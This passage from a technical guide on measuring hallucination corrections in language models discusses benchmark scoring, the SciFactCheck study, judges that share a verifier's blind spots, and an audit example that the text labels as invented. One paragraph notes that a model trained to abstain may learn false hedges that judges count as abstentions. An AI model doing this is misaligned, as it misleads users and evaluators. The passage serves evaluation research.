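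A harmless correction often can't pass a test that has too few questions. If 5% of the answers change and gains exactly balance losses, the developer needs about 1,350 questions to rule out a loss of 1 percentage point. Requiring the correction to pass every test makes failure more likely. If a harmless correction has a 90% chance of passing each of the seven tests for damage, and the tests are independent, it passes all seven only 48% of the time. The remedy is to use larger tests, because loosening the tolerances after seeing the results would defeat their purpose.

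### Current factuality benchmarks

Several recent benchmarks count errors and abstentions separately. The first version of AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The prompt tells the model that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. With $c$ right answers, $p$ partly right, $i$ wrong and $a$ abstentions, the two main scores are

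$$\text{Index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The index is the threshold scoring rule with a penalty of 1. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, 68%, and Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%. From these figures one can work out roughly how the first and third models divided their answers, and how they would have scored if an error cost 3 points:

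| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Index | Score at penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |

Fable would rank first if errors carried no penalty. The ranking depends on how much harm an error does, as with the reward for abstaining in TruthRL.

The hallucination rate is a poor measure of a correction because its denominator leaves out the right answers. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 30 wrong and abstains on 10, for a rate of 75%. The correction then makes it lose ten facts, and it abstains on those questions too. It still gives 30 wrong answers, but the rate falls to 60%, so losing knowledge looks like an improvement. The index falls from 30 to 20, as it should. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination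 rate, 1%, presumably because it declined most questions. The index also has a weakness. A model that always abstains scores zero, which Jackson and colleagues note would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

SimpleQA Verified combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones, using their harmonic mean (F1). *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same measures for FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. OpenAI's o3 got 57.0% right and declined 1.9%, while GPT-5 got 55.7% right and declined 13.3%. GPT-5 had the higher F1 because it was right on 64.3% of the questions it attempted, compared with 58.2% for o3. If o3 and GPT-5 had been one model before and after a correction, its accuracy would have fallen slightly and its F1 would have risen.

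FACTS also has a test that comes closer to measuring informativeness, in which models answer questions about images. People listed the essential facts for each answer, and a judge model checks separately whether the answer covers them and whether it contradicts anything. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of answers and covered the essential facts in 59.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided contradictions in 58.8% and covered the essential facts in 67.7%. Coverage measures lost content better than the number of claims, which BALTO uses for its informativeness score, because deleting a false or irrelevant claim does not lower coverage.

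None of these sets can replace held-out facts that the model already knows, because their compilers favoured questions that models get wrong. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, kept only questions that five strong open models had all failed to answer. A small open model would know few of the answers before its correction, so it would have few to lose.

### Damage that differs by type of error

SciFactCheck shows why a developer should test several kinds of hallucination. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared seven existing models fine-tuned on scientific text with the general models they came from. Each model wrote a paragraph on each of 2,500 scientific concepts, from fields such as engineering and philosophy, and then gave references for it. The table shows the average share of claims supported by a survey paper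 on the concept (with a deduction for short answers) and a score for whether the references exist. It also shows how certain the wording was, on a scale from 1 to 6, and the model's average log-probability per token, where a value closer to zero means more internal confidence.

| General model → scientific model | Supported claims | Real references | Certainty of wording | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
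| Tulu-2-7B → SciTulu | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 | 4.77 → 4.82 | −0.166 → −0.228 |
| Tulu-2-70B → SciTulu | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 | 4.79 → 4.80 | −0.205 → −0.169 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → OpenScholar | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 | 4.79 → 4.79 | −0.360 → −0.374 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → SciLitLLM1.5 | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 | 4.78 → 4.75 | −0.116 → −0.173 |
| Qwen2.5-14B → SciLitLLM1.5 | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 | 4.81 → 4.79 | −0.114 → −0.105 |
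| Qwen3-8B → S1-Base | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 | 4.85 → 4.91 | −0.097 → −0.141 |
| Qwen3-32B → S1-Base | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 | 4.83 → 4.85 | −0.149 → −0.108 |

References got worse in all seven pairs, but the share of supported claims hardly changed for the two SciTulu models. SciTulu-70B would have passed a test of claims alone, although its score for references fell by two fifths. Across answers, the measures were almost uncorrelated, so a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the others.

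Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that scientific models have lower internal confidence but use more assertive wording. This is true of the group as a whole but of only three of the seven pairs, and in one of those, OpenScholar, both changes are tiny. Internal confidence rose in all three pairs with more than 8 billion parameters.

The score for references also combines two problems, inventing references and giving too few. It is the harmonic mean of the share of a model's references that exist and the number of real references divided by five, capped at 1. A model that gives just one reference scores 0.33 even if that reference exists. Part of the decline could therefore come from the model giving fewer references rather than inventing more.

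The study did not test a correction for hallucination. The scientific models differ in training method and data, and Abu Ahmad and colleagues say they can't attribute the decline to any single cause. A developer can avoid that difficulty by training matched controls.

### Judges that share the verifier's blind spots

If the model that supplied the training penalty also scores the result, the developer will overestimate the improvement. Suppose that a set of answers contains 100 false claims and the verifier can recognise 80 of them. It never notices the other 20, which might all be wrong dates. Training removes nine tenths of the errors that the verifier recognises and none of the rest:

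| | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All false claims | 100 | 28 | 72% |
| Found by the training verifier | 80 | 8 | 90% |
| Found by a judge that misses a random 20% | 80 | 22 | 72% |

The second judge misses just as many errors at the start, but it measures the reduction correctly because its misses are independent of the verifier's. The Mask-DPO results fit this pattern, since the detector used in training measured a much larger gain than FactScore did.

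Using a different judge model isn't enough if both models rely on the same evidence. Abu Ahmad and colleagues had people check 958 claims. VeriScore, a metric based on web search, agreed with people's judgments better (Cohen's kappa of 0.27) than a metric based on survey papers did (0.05). But the annotators had used VeriScore's own search results as their main reference, and the researchers point out that the agreement may come from this shared evidence. The annotators also agreed only modestly with each other, with a kappa of 0.30.

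Abstention training also produces the kind of answer that is hardest for judges to classify. Haas and colleagues had a judge model grade each answer ten times at a high temperature, and many of the answers whose grades varied most were hedges or soft refusals. Asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, one model answered that the show never gives the number, although the reference answer is seven. A judge may count this as an abstention, but it is a false statement about the show. A model trained to abstain could learn to make such statements in place of its old errors.

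Repeated grading finds answers that a judge grades inconsistently, but misses those it always gets wrong. To find those, people have to check a sample of the claims that the training verifier accepted. Software can also detect some errors. Abu Ahmad and colleagues looked up references in CrossRef, a database of publications, and the lookup gave the right result for 90% of the 115 references that a person also checked. Only 25 of the 35 references that existed were relevant to the topic, which the lookup could not have revealed.

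### An invented audit

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer trains a model to stop guessing the capitals of little-known districts, using five corrected runs, each with a matched control. On unseen districts, the controls on average answer 20% of questions correctly, answer 70% incorrectly and abstain on 10%. The corrected models average 19%, 21% and 60%. The index rises from −50 to −2, and the developer writes in a draft announcement that the correction removed 70% of the errors.

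The developer had set tolerances for damage in advance. The upper limit is the average loss plus 2.13 standard errors, instead of 1.645, because five pairs give only a rough estimate of how much the runs vary. All figures except the last column are percentages or percentage points.

| Test | Control | Corrected | Standard error | Upper limit of loss | Tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
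| Unsupported claims in summaries | 6.0 | 6.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | Pass |
| Known facts, distant | 95.0 | 94.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | Pass |
| Known facts, close | 95.0 | 89.0 | 0.6 | 7.3 | 1 | **Fail** |
| Abstention on general questions | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | Pass |
| Essential facts covered in long answers | 71.0 | 70.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 | Pass |
| MMLU | 65.0 | 64.9 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 1 | Pass |
| Harmful requests accepted | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Pass |

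The close facts are the capitals of countries and well-known provinces. The lower limit of the loss on these facts is 4.7 points, so the result is a clear failure rather than inconclusive. If the developer had pooled all the known facts, with close facts making up 5% of them, the average loss would have been about 0.6 points, which is within the tolerance.

To find the cause, the developer counts wrong answers and abstentions on the close facts separately. Wrong answers have stayed at 3%, while abstentions have risen from 2% to 8%. When told to guess, the controls get 96% right and the corrected models 95%. The corrected models can therefore still produce most of the missing answers, but they have learned to decline questions about capitals too readily. The developer adds contrast examples in which the model names well-known capitals, since a stronger KL penalty on unrelated text would do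 little to fix this. The developer then trains all five pairs again and repeats the audit with a new set of close facts, because the old set has now influenced the training.
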